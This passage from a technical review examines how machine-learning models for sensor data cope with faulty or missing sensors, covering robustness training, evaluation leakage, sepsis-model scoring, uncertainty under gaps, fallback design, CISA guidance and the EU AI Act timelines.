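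### What the training gains and what it costs

Brandt and colleagues applied three of these methods to TST, the Transformer in their benchmark. Their averages over the nine datasets differ from those of the ordinary version as follows.

| Model | Degradation ratio | Change in clean error | Change in error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 1.72 | | |
| Transformer, sensor dropout | 1.48 | +27% | +10% |
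| Transformer, adversarial training | 1.25 | +33% | −3% |
| Transformer, self-supervised pretraining | 1.27 | +20% | −11% |
| XGBoost, no special training | 1.28 | +9% | −19% |

All three methods improved the ratio, but much of the improvement came from an increase in its denominator, the error on clean data. Sensor dropout made the Transformer worse both with and without faults. Self-supervised pretraining did best of the three, but on the heart-rate data it raised the clean error from 6.9 to 15.5 beats per minute, and under faults the model was slightly worse than the naive predictor. XGBoost, with no preparation for faults, made smaller errors under them than any of the three, so a developer should probably try boosted trees before spending weeks making a neural network robust.

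The harm from dropout may be due to how heavily Brandt and colleagues applied it. Their program picked one of the possible combinations of working sensors at random, so about half the channels were blank in a typical example. On the racing-car data, which has 22 channels, the chance of an example with no blank channels was about one in four million. Milder dropout has done less harm elsewhere. *PULSE* (2026) reports that, on its dataset for recognising everyday activities from body sensors, blanking each type of sensor with a probability of 0.3 raised the F1 score by 0.056 when motion capture was missing and did not reduce it when all the sensors worked.

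*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) used a dropout rate of 0.2 to train detectors of earthquakes and machine faults. With all sensors working, every detector had an AUROC of about 0.99, and simple networks stayed accurate as sensors were lost. Kurosawa also credits dropout with protecting a more elaborate network against noise, because that network's AUROC in heavy noise fell from 0.899 to 0.603 when it was trained without dropout. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks had the same dropout training and their AUROC in somewhat lighter noise was only 0.53 to 0.57, against 0.94 for the elaborate network.

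Windmann and colleagues found smaller gains and smaller drawbacks. The table shows the worst-case ratio averaged over their five trained models. An ensemble here is a group of networks whose forecasts the developer combines.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fault augmentation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Transformer | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
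| Traffic | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Beijing air | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Adversarial training helped on datasets where noise and other wrong values did the most damage, such as the turbine data, but not where stuck or missing channels did. That fits the method, which trains the model on small shifts to every reading, and these don't resemble the loss of a whole channel. Fault augmentation was tested more strictly than in most studies, because the faults used in training differed from the ones used for scoring. Its gains on the turbine and Beijing data changed sign when the researchers retrained with other random seeds. Ensembles barely improved the ratio but lowered the error, with and without faults, on all four datasets.

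Adversarial training hardly changed the clean error here, unlike in MuViS-C. Tuning could be one reason, since Windmann and colleagues chose settings by clean error alone, which favours gentle training, while Brandt and colleagues also rewarded robustness. But clean errors barely changed when Windmann and colleagues chose settings on faulty data instead, so the difference in tasks must matter too.

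Reversible instance normalisation, a popular technique, subtracts each channel's recent average before forecasting and adds it back afterwards, which helps when the normal level changes over time. On the traffic data it cut the error on clean inputs by 0.063 but raised the error under the worst fault by 0.071, likely because a biased sensor has a biased average. If a power transformer's oil thermometer reads 5 °C too high, the method adds those 5 °C back into the forecast.

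### When a detector finds the faulty sensor

Sensor dropout looks much better if a separate detector flags the bad channel and the control system replaces its readings with the channel's average from the training data. Brandt and colleagues tested this by blanking one channel at a time.

With dropout training, the Transformer's degradation ratio was 1.03, so losing a sensor, which it had trained for, barely affected its performance. The same replacement left the ordinary Transformer with a ratio of 1.72, ModernTCN with 2.07 and XGBoost with 1.36. Knowing which sensor has failed is therefore of little use unless the model has learned to work without it.

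The dropout model's actual error in this test, averaged over the datasets, was 24% lower than the ordinary Transformer's and 11% lower than XGBoost's. Heart rate was again an exception. ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 8.2 beats per minute but stayed well below the dropout model's, which rose only from 12.1 to 13.2.

Whether dropout helps depends on how often sensors fail. On the tyre data, the ordinary Transformer's error was 3.8 degrees with all sensors and 9.0 with one replaced, while the dropout version's error was about 4.6 in both cases. If a plant runs only one of them, the dropout version has a lower average error when a sensor is out more than about 16% of the time.

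The dropout model's ratio of 1.03 also depends on a perfect fault detector. The cross-sensor check on simulated jet engines described earlier caught 37% of the faulty rows. At that rate, if the missed faults were as harmful as average, the ratio would be about 0.37 × 1.03 + 0.63 × 1.48, or 1.3. The missed faults are probably milder, so the true ratio may be lower.

### One fault at a time, simulated and uncalibrated

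MuViS-C corrupts a single channel and SensorFault-Bench applies a single type of fault, but sensors that share a cable, a battery or a clock often fail together. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a force sensor for surgical robots that has eight channels on four optical fibres, so one broken fibre removes two channels. If each channel failed independently 1% of the time, a given pair would be out together 0.01% of the time, but if their shared fibre were broken 1% of the time, they would be out together 1% of the time. The developers therefore blanked these pairs, as well as single channels, during training.

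Group failures also do more damage. In *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), scattered gaps lowered a Transformer's F1 score by 1.6 points and gaps in time lowered it by 2.2, but losing related sensors together lowered it by between 5.6 and 8.3. The grid study shows that testing sensors one at a time can miss this. Losing any one relay near the middle substation changed the location error by less than 2%, presumably because its neighbours made up for it, but losing the whole substation doubled the error.

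A second gap is that neither benchmark includes feedback. Both replay old records, so a faulty estimate cannot affect the process. In a plant, a controller may act on that estimate and change the process, as with the thermostat that cools a room too far. Robotics researchers have gone further here, because a bad sensor can make a robot fall. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) hid sensor readings while training the controllers themselves.

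The faults are also artificial, and there is very little evidence that models rank the same under simulated faults as under real ones. Windmann and colleagues recommend that operators check the ranking against recorded faults from their own system, and they describe their benchmark as a way to screen models before that check. Chesterman and colleagues come closer to field conditions because their wind turbine records contain real sensor failures. They use a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden readings from the visible ones.

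The severities don't come from field data either. For a turbine exhaust temperature with a standard deviation of 15 °C, the largest bias in MuViS-C is 45 °C, which a thermocouple drifting by 1 °C a month would take almost four years to reach. The simulated drift is also unrealistic because it builds up within a single input window, which may be only 20 readings long. Real drift takes months, so it looks like a small constant bias in any one window.

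An engineer can correct for much of this by rerunning the test with numbers from their own site. If technicians recalibrate the thermocouple whenever its error reaches 5 °C, the relevant severity is 5/45, or about 0.11, and the average over the whole range up to 45 °C is of little use. The maintenance log can provide the other details the test needs, including which faults occur, how long they last and which sensors fail together.

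## Deciding whether a model is ready, and running it when sensors fail

A stress test built from a site's maintenance log covers only the faults that somebody recorded. Whoever approves the model needs broader evidence and a plan for sensor failures that the tests didn't cover.

### Six tests, weakest first

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error on hidden readings | Whether the filling method can recover values that a sensor did record | Whether predictions improve, or how good the estimates are for readings that never arrived |
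| Prediction with simulated gaps | How much accuracy the final model loses for a given share and shape of gap | The effect of gaps with other shapes or causes |
| Prediction on recorded faults | How the model copes with real faults, including several at once | Faults that nobody noticed, or that have not happened yet |
| A later time period | Whether the model survives new sensors, recalibration and changed habits of recording | Whether it will survive the next change |
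| Another site | Whether it works with different equipment, staff and patients | Which of those differences caused any loss |
| Silent trial in live use | Whether it works on the live feed, with late messages and default values | How staff will respond to it, and how their response will change the data |

Reconstruction error comes first because, as the comparisons of filling methods showed, it is a poor guide to the final prediction. The test on a later period works only if all the test data come after all the training data. If a developer picks test days at random from three years of records, each test day has training days before and after it, and the test never includes a recalibration that the model hasn't already learned from.

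In a silent trial, the model runs on the live feed and stores its predictions, but nobody acts on them. This can expose errors that tests on historical data would miss. For example, a nurse may draw blood at 06:00 and the laboratory may report the result at 07:10, while the database records its time as 06:00. In the historical data, the result seems available for a prediction at 06:30, but in live use it isn't.

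Silent trials are slow when the events are rare. Suppose again that one turbine-day in a thousand precedes a failure. A fleet of 100 turbines needs 300 days to produce 30 such days. Even a model that catches all 30 may miss one failure in ten over the long run, because a model with that miss rate has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. And if a critical reading is unavailable one time in thirteen, as on the Texas grid, it will be missing on only about two of the 30 days. A silent trial therefore can't replace the simulated tests. Engineers can test more cases with missing readings during the trial by running a second copy of the model on the same feed and blanking some of its channels.

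### Choosing a model on the wrong kind of gap

Simulated gaps in data can mislead a developer choosing between models if they don't follow the same pattern as real gaps. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this harms the choice. The study trained three classifiers on complete records from 64 public datasets, each with one channel per record. The first classifier finds the most similar training record, the second (MiniRocket) runs thousands of small filters over the series, and the third uses ten summary figures such as the mean and slope.

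They then hid 5% to 30% of the readings in the validation data, either as scattered points or as one block, and filled the gaps with straight lines. They tested the classifier with the best validation score on a test set with gaps of the same shape or the other shape. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged across classes.

| Share of readings missing | Accuracy lost by choosing on the wrong shape (percentage points) | How often the choice changed |
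|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 28% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 37% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 48% |

The average loss over all six rates of missing data was 1.14 points, and accuracy fell on 49 of the 64 datasets. Most of the loss came from choosing a model on data with block gaps and then testing it on data with scattered gaps, which lowered accuracy by 1.84 points. The reverse mistake lowered it by 0.44 points, which could be chance. MiniRocket was the best choice for 84% of the tests with scattered gaps, but validation on blocks made the other two look better than they were. The blocks in this test could run off the end of a record and continue at its start, which splits the gap in two. With blocks that stayed in one piece, the average loss rose to 1.67 points, and to 3.65 points when 30% of the data was missing.

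These losses are modest compared with the difference in accuracy between scattered gaps and blocks in the same study. The best of the three classifiers averaged 81.5% on scattered gaps and 70.4% on blocks. So a developer who tests on scattered gaps for a plant whose links fail for an hour at a time will probably still choose a reasonable model, but will overestimate its accuracy by about 11 points.

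The study's exact numbers are hard to apply elsewhere because all its gaps were random, its training data had none, and it filled every gap with a straight line. The result also depends on having one classifier that is usually much better than the others. With three similar candidates, a wrong choice would matter less.

### Leakage from repeated measurements

Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training, so the model performs better in testing than in use. It happens easily with sensor data because one machine or patient supplies thousands of similar examples.

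*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated the sources of this error using 306 recordings of 165 people walking, some with Parkinson's disease. Eighteen channels recorded the force of their feet on the ground. Each model used 1.28 seconds of readings to predict a third of a second of force shortly afterwards. The recordings gave 51,129 examples, and neighbouring ones shared about 64% of their time span. An error of 1 in the table is roughly what a model would get by always predicting the average.

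| How the test examples relate to the training data | GRU | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, overlapping in time | 0.123 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| Same recordings, but no overlap | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.157 |
| People absent from the training data | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

A developer who split the examples at random would choose the GRU, a recurrent network that performs worst of the three on new people. Overlap explains only about a quarter of the GRU's optimistic score. Most of the rest probably comes from the model learning how each person walks. Subramanian tested this on the 54 people with more than one recording, and the GRU's error fell from 0.218 to 0.156 when the training data included a different recording of the same person.

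Whether this familiarity counts as leakage depends on how the operator will use the model. If a company will run it on the same 40 turbines that supplied the training data, the familiarity is a legitimate advantage, and the right test uses data from a later period on those machines. If a vendor will sell the model to other plants, whole machines, and preferably whole sites, must be kept out of training, as in the factory study by Poland and colleagues.

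The same experiments show why a model has to pass all the tests, not just the one that looks hardest. The walking data came from three studies, and training on two and testing on the third raised the three models' errors by only 4% to 9%. Hiding half of the time steps roughly tripled the errors. A model that transfers well between sites with complete data can still fail badly when readings go missing.

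### Filling the gaps before splitting the data

Developers often clean a whole table and fill in its missing values before dividing it into training and test sets. The damage ranges from negligible to total, depending on the filling method.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict deaths, and lactate is missing for many patients. The developer fills the gaps with a program that predicts each column from all the others, and leaves the column for death in the table. If lactate averages 4 mmol/L in patients who died and 2 in those who survived, the program fills in roughly 4 for the deaths and 2 for the survivors. The model can then use these values to separate deaths from survivors almost perfectly among test patients who had no lactate result. This advantage disappears when the model is used on new patients, because their outcomes aren't yet known.

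Filling gaps with the column mean leaks much less information about the test period. If a turbine's exhaust averages 550 °C over ten training months and 574 °C over two test months, the mean of the whole record is 554 °C, which reveals little about the test months. Interpolating across the boundary between the two periods is worse, because it calculates missing training values partly from test readings. A neural network trained on all the machines to fill gaps can also memorise how the test machines behave.

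To fix this, the developer should first split the data into training and test parts, by machine or patient and by time, as the intended use requires. The developer then calculates every average, outlier limit and scaling factor from the training part alone, trains the method for filling missing values there too, and applies all of them unchanged to the test part. Cross-validation repeats the test on different parts of the data, so the developer must redo these steps each time. If the model will run live, the method should also use only past readings to fill gaps in the test data.

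### One sepsis model, several scores

A developer can avoid every kind of leakage and still get very different scores for the same model, depending on which predictions count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, demonstrates this. The researchers took a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, the Boston data, and applied it without retraining to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units. Sepsis began in 4,134 of them, or 10.3%. They scored the predictions in three ways:

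- Continuous evaluation scores every hourly prediction, and a prediction of sepsis is correct if the condition begins within the next six hours.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation scores one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis begins.
- Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score during the stay.

With continuous evaluation, the model's AUROC was 0.84 on American test patients and 0.67 on patients at a Berlin hospital. Fixed-horizon evaluation gave 0.61 on the Berlin data. Evaluation by peak score gave about 0.67, which rose to about 0.75 after one adjustment to the comparison patients. The same model's AUROC on the same hospital's data therefore ranged from 0.61 to about 0.75, depending on how it was evaluated.

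The adjustment matters because patients without sepsis have no moment of onset at which their record should stop. If the evaluation uses their whole stay, they often have more hours of predictions than patients with sepsis, and so more chances of a high score. For example, suppose a model outputs a random number every hour, giving each sepsis patient 24 scores and each other patient 72. When a patient with sepsis is compared with one without, the highest of their 96 scores has a 75% chance of belonging to the patient without sepsis. The AUROC is then 0.25, when random guessing should give 0.5. The Berlin researchers corrected for this by giving each comparison patient the onset time of a randomly chosen sepsis patient.

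Fixed-horizon evaluation has a different bias. Without matched times, it scores patients who never had sepsis shortly before they leave, when they are usually stable and easy to classify. Matching lowered the score by 0.14 on the American data. Nurses also cannot use the method at the bedside, because nobody knows when a patient is six hours from sepsis, so the researchers prefer continuous evaluation. The choice of evaluation method can change which model scores higher. In Berlin, the fixed-horizon score without matching favoured logistic regression over the neural network.

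None of these scores measures how many alarms the staff would get. At a threshold that detects 80% of sepsis onsets, the network raised 0.25 alarms an hour for each American patient without sepsis and 0.55 in Berlin. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut the Berlin rate to 0.14, which is still about 40 false alarms a day on a ward with 12 patients without sepsis.

The drop from 0.84 to 0.67 is far larger than the average loss at new hospitals, and the study doesn't establish why. The Berlin records had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, which changes the label. The network also received an indicator for every missing input, which may mean something different in Berlin if the two hospitals order tests for different reasons. The team excluded stays with gaps of 12 hours or more, so the 0.67 doesn't show how the network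 performs when a patient's monitor is offline all night.

### Confident because the data are missing

A model with mediocre accuracy could still be useful if it could flag its own doubtful predictions. Weatherhead and Goldenberg decided which gaps to fill by measuring how much a network's answers vary when dropout stays on. Subramanian tested whether the same technique could flag doubtful predictions, and it failed.

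| Input to the Transformer | Error | Stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| Half of the time steps hidden | 0.61 | 0.014 |
| Half of the channels hidden | 0.65 | 0.012 |

When half of the time steps were missing, the error more than tripled while the model's variance estimate fell by about half, so an operator who relied on that estimate would have trusted the model more as its predictions got worse.

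The way the gaps were filled probably explains this. Subramanian replaced each missing reading with the channel's average, which is 0 in standardised data. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, and five versions of a network have learned slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. If x is 1.5, they predict between 2.7 and 3.3, close to the true value of 3. If x is missing and replaced with 0, all five predict exactly 0, so they agree completely but are wrong by 3. The method measures the network's uncertainty about the rule, not the uncertainty about the missing input.

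Withholding the least certain predictions didn't help much even with complete data. When Subramanian set a threshold to keep about half of the predictions, the GRU's error fell from 0.200 to 0.183 and the Transformer's rose from 0.179 to 0.182. This was one simple method on one dataset, and methods that need more computation may do better.

Two other approaches deal with the missing input directly. One is multiple imputation, which runs the model on several plausible values of that input. In the example, values of −1, 0 and 1 for x give predictions of −2, 0 and 2, and this spread correctly shows that the answer is very uncertain. The other approach measures errors separately for each kind of gap. If, in validation, 90% of load forecasts made without the temperature channel fell within 180 MW of the actual load, the system can attach ±180 MW to its forecast whenever that channel is out. This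 margin stays valid only while the gaps have the same causes as in validation.

### Watching the inputs

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice for companies that use AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends logging every input and output with its time, setting limits for safe behaviour, and deciding in advance when to return to a system without AI.

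Useful logs for a sensor model record, for each channel, the share of readings missing, the age of the last reading, the time since its value last changed, and the results of the range and cross-sensor checks described earlier. Storing the value the model received also helps engineers later tell a real zero from one that the control system wrote to fill a gap.

It is safer to base the alert limit for missing data on the worst ordinary days of the past few months than to assume that readings are lost independently. For example, a channel that normally loses 4% of its one-minute readings loses about 58 of 1,440 in a day. If the losses were independent, a normal day would rarely lose more than 80. But a link that fails for an hour removes 60 readings, so real daily counts vary far more, and a limit of 80 would raise frequent alerts.

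Monitoring a model's output can reveal problems that input checks miss. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the first wave of COVID-19 patients had set off too many. The readings were probably accurate, but the patient population had changed.

### Telling the model which sensors are down

Many forecasting models combine readings from all the sensors in a network, because each sensor's readings help predict its neighbours'. A failed sensor can then spoil the forecasts for working ones. Suppose a model averages the readings of four neighbouring traffic detectors, all showing traffic two standard deviations above normal. If two detectors fail and the system fills in their average readings, the average across the four drops from two standard deviations above normal to one, and the forecasts for the two working detectors are based on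 lighter traffic than there really is.

Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, give the forecasting model a list of the sensors that are down. The model turns each sensor's recent readings into a set of numbers, then combines these sets across the network. For a sensor on the list, it predicts the set from the working sensors before combining them, so it never treats an average as a real reading. They trained the model by hiding random sensors and tested it on recorded data with simulated outages.

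The table compares forecasts with those of a simpler model that uses only each sensor's own history. The figures show how much lower the mean squared error was than the simpler model's, so a negative number means the simpler model did better. The researchers scored only sensors that kept working.

| Network | Combined model, all sensors working | Combined model, half of the sensors down | With the list, half of the sensors down |
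|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 358 detectors | 42.9% | −7.4% | 42.0% |
| Highway, 307 detectors | 62.8% | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Highway, 170 detectors | 39.2% | 29.1% | 49.0% |

With the list of failed sensors, the model kept its whole advantage, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary one when every sensor worked. Withholding the list from the same trained model raised its error by 31% to 38%, so its accuracy depended substantially on that information. The method also beat an alternative that reconstructs the missing readings, by 14% and 29% on the first two networks.

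On the third network, oddly, the model's error was about 15% lower with half the detectors not reporting than with all of them working. This suggests that something in those detectors' readings was harming the forecasts, but the result comes from only two training runs.

On a record of 321 electricity customers, combining the channels lowered the error by only 4.4% to begin with, and the list made no difference. Shabanpour and colleagues conclude that an operator can train both kinds of model on complete data and compare them. If the combined model is barely better, the simpler one will do just as well, and errors in one channel can't spread to the others.

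The list has to be right, though. The researchers assume that the monitoring system reports every failure, which is reasonable for a detector that stops transmitting. A stuck or drifting detector keeps transmitting, so it gets onto the list only if one of the checks catches it. The simulated failures were also scattered at random across the network, whereas a power cut takes out neighbouring sensors together, and a failed sensor's neighbours are often the most useful for filling in its missing readings.

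### Falling back, abstaining and handing over

If a company can't retrain its model, it can keep a simpler one ready. On the network of 358 detectors, the ordinary combined model was still 8.6% better than the simple one with 40% of the detectors down, but 7.4% worse with half down. A straight line between the two points puts the changeover at about 45%. On the other two highway networks, the combined model stayed ahead throughout, so each site has to find its own limit. A system could then work through four states:

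| Sensors | What the system does |
|---|---|
| All important channels pass the checks | Runs the main model |
| Some are down, but within the tested limit | Runs the main model and gives it the list |
| More are down than the tested limit | Switches to the simple model |
| The simple model's own inputs are down | Shows "no prediction" and alerts an operator |

The system should return to the main model only after the sensors have worked without interruption for, say, 30 minutes. Otherwise, an intermittent connection will make it switch back and forth between models. Engineers have to test the simple backup model as carefully as the main one, because it will run only when sensors have failed.

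When a model abstains, operators have to be able to see that it has done so, because an alarm system that has stopped working looks like one with nothing to report. During the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio utility stalled, and the operators worked for more than an hour without knowing that they had no alarms.

Public accounts of a machine learning model losing its sensors in live use are hard to find, so the clearest evidence about handing control to people comes from older automation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot, which did not use machine learning, disconnected as designed, leaving the pilots to fly. French investigators found that the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. In that time one pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.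 It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The system had correctly detected the bad data and handed control to trained pilots, but they were not ready to take over.

CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails. They recommend that operators practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and that companies write down what to do when the output is wrong. They also want a person involved before AI changes how equipment runs, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Pendleton and colleagues, however, expect AI to gradually replace staff, leaving fewer chances for anyone to step in.

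A person can take over from a failed model only if there is time. If a load-forecasting model fails at noon, an engineer might still have an hour to prepare the next schedule by hand. Protection equipment that must disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second needs an automatic fallback, such as a conventional relay.

### What the rules require

The main legal duties on data quality are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 10, the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk systems must be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Companies must examine how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data, identify gaps and shortcomings, and work out how to address them. They must also take account of the setting in which customers will use the system.

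Article 10 doesn't require perfect data, and the gap audit described earlier would be a sensible first step towards meeting it. The article covers data used to build and test a model, but not the readings the model receives in use. Article 15 deals with those indirectly, by requiring high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for instance with backups. Article 26 makes the organisation using the system responsible for the quality of any input data it controls.

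These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 2 December 2027 |
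| AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, which would normally include sepsis warning software | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in factory machinery | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

The original dates were August 2026 for the first two rows and August 2027 for the others. According to a summary in the National Law Review, companies should not treat the change as a general pause. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the existing machinery rules. Lawmakers considered similar treatment for medical devices but rejected it, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Makers of those devices will have to meet both sets of rules.

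Many models in this field may fall outside the high-risk group. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Its preamble excludes systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency. A model that shuts down an overheating turbine would clearly count as a safety component, but one that schedules maintenance to save money probably wouldn't, unless a missed warning could injure somebody. A load-forecasting model is harder to classify, because companies use it both to buy power cheaply and to keep enough generators running.

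A further exemption covers older systems. If a company lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The preamble doesn't say whether retraining on repaired data counts as a significant change. If it does, a company could have a reason not to retrain a flawed model.

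The advice from CISA and its partners is voluntary. They acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly concern office computing and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They also advise against using large language models for safety decisions and recommend testing AI systems on separate equipment before moving to a live plant.

They leave the numbers to each operator. Their made-up example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example requires false alarms to be rare but doesn't cover missing or faulty sensors. A company that adopts it could also require the model to catch 70% of failures with any two channels blank, and to show "no prediction" when more than two are blank.
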